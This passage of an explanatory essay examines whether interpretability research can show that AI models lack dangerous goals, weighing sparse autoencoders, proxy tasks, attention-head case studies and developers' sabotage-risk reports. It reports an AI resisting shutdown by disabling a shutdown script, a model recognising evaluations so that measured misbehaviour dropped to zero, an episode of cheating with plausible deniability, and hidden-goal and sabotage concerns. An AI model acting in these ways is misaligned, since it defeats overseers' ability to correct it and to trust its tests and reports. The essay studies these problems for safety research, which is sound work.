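Anthropic acknowledges in its post that missing features seem "hard to deal with" and that these experiments might not work out. It also warns that a feature for harmful intent would probably be active when the model writes about a villain like Voldemort, and that harm may depend on how features combine in circuits. Anthropic presents two other sketches and concludes that none of the three fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

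### Judging methods by what they can do

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a different goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and they now judge methods on "proxy tasks", concrete tests on current models that stand in for problems they expect with future ones.

The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. They spent much of 2024 on SAE research and measured progress largely by reconstruction error, but they couldn't say how low the error had to be or how a given error affected an SAE's usefulness. They see no sign that the error will go away. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs did help reveal things nobody was looking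 for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team now recommends SAEs for discovery, and purpose-built datasets once researchers know what they want to study.

One of their examples shows that researchers can explain a single observed behaviour without a catalogue of features or any other look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

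However, this result doesn't show that the model would accept being shut down in every other situation. Nanda does not expect interpretability to provide that kind of assurance. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised his view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

One objection in Olah's essay to starting from a task or a hypothesis is that researchers can easily find support for a wrong idea. For example, a classifier can detect dog heads using a layer of a vision model that has features only for snouts, fur and eyes, and a researcher might then conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature. Nanda and colleagues would respond by testing what the hypothesis predicts about the model's behaviour, as they did with the shutdown prompt. This is a good answer when there is a behaviour to predict, but it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody has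 thought of. Nanda and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on one proxy task. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass its test and miss strategic deception.

Proxy tasks can still help with claims of absence, because they can be used to estimate $c$. In one test that Nanda and colleagues recommend, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and a second team tries to discover it without being told what it is. If the second team succeeded with all ten of ten models, one could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on such models is above 74 per cent, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The estimate doesn't require a complete list of features, but it applies only to goals like those the researchers trained in, and goals that emerge in ordinary training may be harder to find.

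### Starting with single cases

Luger and colleagues argue that researchers should learn from individual heads while the right unit for attention layers is still unknown. Unlike Nanda's team, they hope to decompose whole layers eventually.

Luger and colleagues point out that even the right units could be hard to describe. A head's attention score can depend on as many independent pairs of directions as the head has dimensions, which makes the score hard to describe. They suspect that simple units with one pair each cannot reproduce every head. Most attention features may need only two to six pairs, about as many as researchers have managed to interpret before, but some may need nearly as many as a whole head. A list could then be complete and still contain entries that nobody can describe, which would break the third premise of the argument from enumeration.

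Case studies are well suited to explaining one observed behaviour, such as how a model picks the answer to a multiple-choice question. They can't rule out other features, even in the head under study. The same-set suppression head, for example, was active in passages that its description did not fit.

A sceptic could also object that studying heads one at a time will never explain a whole layer. Luger and colleagues see case studies partly as a way to test decomposition methods. If a method can't separate the three behaviours of the line-width head, researchers have little reason to trust it on a whole layer. That seems a sensible use, although it tests a method only on behaviours clear enough for someone to describe. The team is unsure whether researchers should do more case studies first or need to solve the theoretical problems before they can make progress.

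### Would anyone be able to read a complete list?

The dictionary that HeadVis uses has ten million features. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work.

Olah's main reply is that features form families. A large database can be understandable because its entries follow a pattern, and he hopes the same is true of features. Most of his evidence comes from vision models, where similar features recur at different angles and sizes. The smooth distribution of group sizes that Jermyn and colleagues found in attention features is less encouraging. Relying on families also makes it risky to claim that something is absent, because a researcher who reads a few members of each family has to assume the rest are similar.

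AI systems could also read the list. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but he questions whether people should trust one AI to audit another. He also worries that interpretability would then tend to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. In Anthropic's 2024 sketch, the features are labelled by a weaker model, chosen because it showed no ability to carry out sabotage. But labelling the subtlest features might require a model strong enough to raise the same concern.

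Understanding the features a search finds seems a smaller problem than finding them all. Researchers can estimate how much work labelling will take and check a sample of the labels, but reading more carefully will never reveal a feature the search missed.

### Can behavioural tests cover the gap?

If researchers can't list every feature, they could instead test how a model behaves in many situations. Such tests can be misleading, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

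Here, a behavioural test suggested that a problem was absent, and researchers corrected that result by finding a direction inside the model. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so they needed no catalogue of features. But 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, because the intervention only partly solved the problem and changing a model's activations can have side effects.

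Combining behavioural tests with a search for features helps if the two miss different things. If each misses half of all dangerous behaviours, independently of the other, together they miss a quarter. But researchers often run both on similar texts. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger that none of those texts contains. The behavioural tests will miss the misbehaviour, and the features responsible may never become active, so a search based on activations could miss them too. Control measures, such as having a trusted model monitor every output, can limit the damage from what both methods miss, but they don't show that the model is free of dangerous behaviour.

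### What have developers claimed from interpretability?

Developers' safety assessments from 2025 and 2026 contain claims of both presence and absence. The finding about Sonnet 4.5 was a claim of presence, and so was one about Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's own assessment, reports that during one episode of misbehaviour, a tool that describes the model's activations in words produced "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, and not pursuing hidden goals. The tool's output is useful evidence about that episode, but much weaker evidence that the model had no hidden goals.

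Interpretability is less prominent in Anthropic's first full assessment of sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals. In their published summary, they based the overall conclusion on the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, and did not mention interpretability. The assessment was a trial run, and Anthropic (2025) stated that its safety policy did not yet depend on the result. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with its estimate of the risk, but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

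By February 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to support a claim of absence. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. METR (2026) reviewed this report too and listed the general claims behind it, three of which closely match the terms in the formula for a clean search:

- Models trained in this way are relatively unlikely to have such goals, which amounts to saying that $p$ is low.
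- Anthropic used simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and outside testing, and "found no evidence" of such goals. This is the clean search.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this one, which implies that $c$ is high.

Anthropic's argument doesn't require a complete list of features, because interpretability is only one of its four sources of evidence. But how much the interpretability work adds depends on how likely it was to find a dangerous goal if there was one. Finding planted goals would be better evidence of that likelihood than the number of features the researchers examined.
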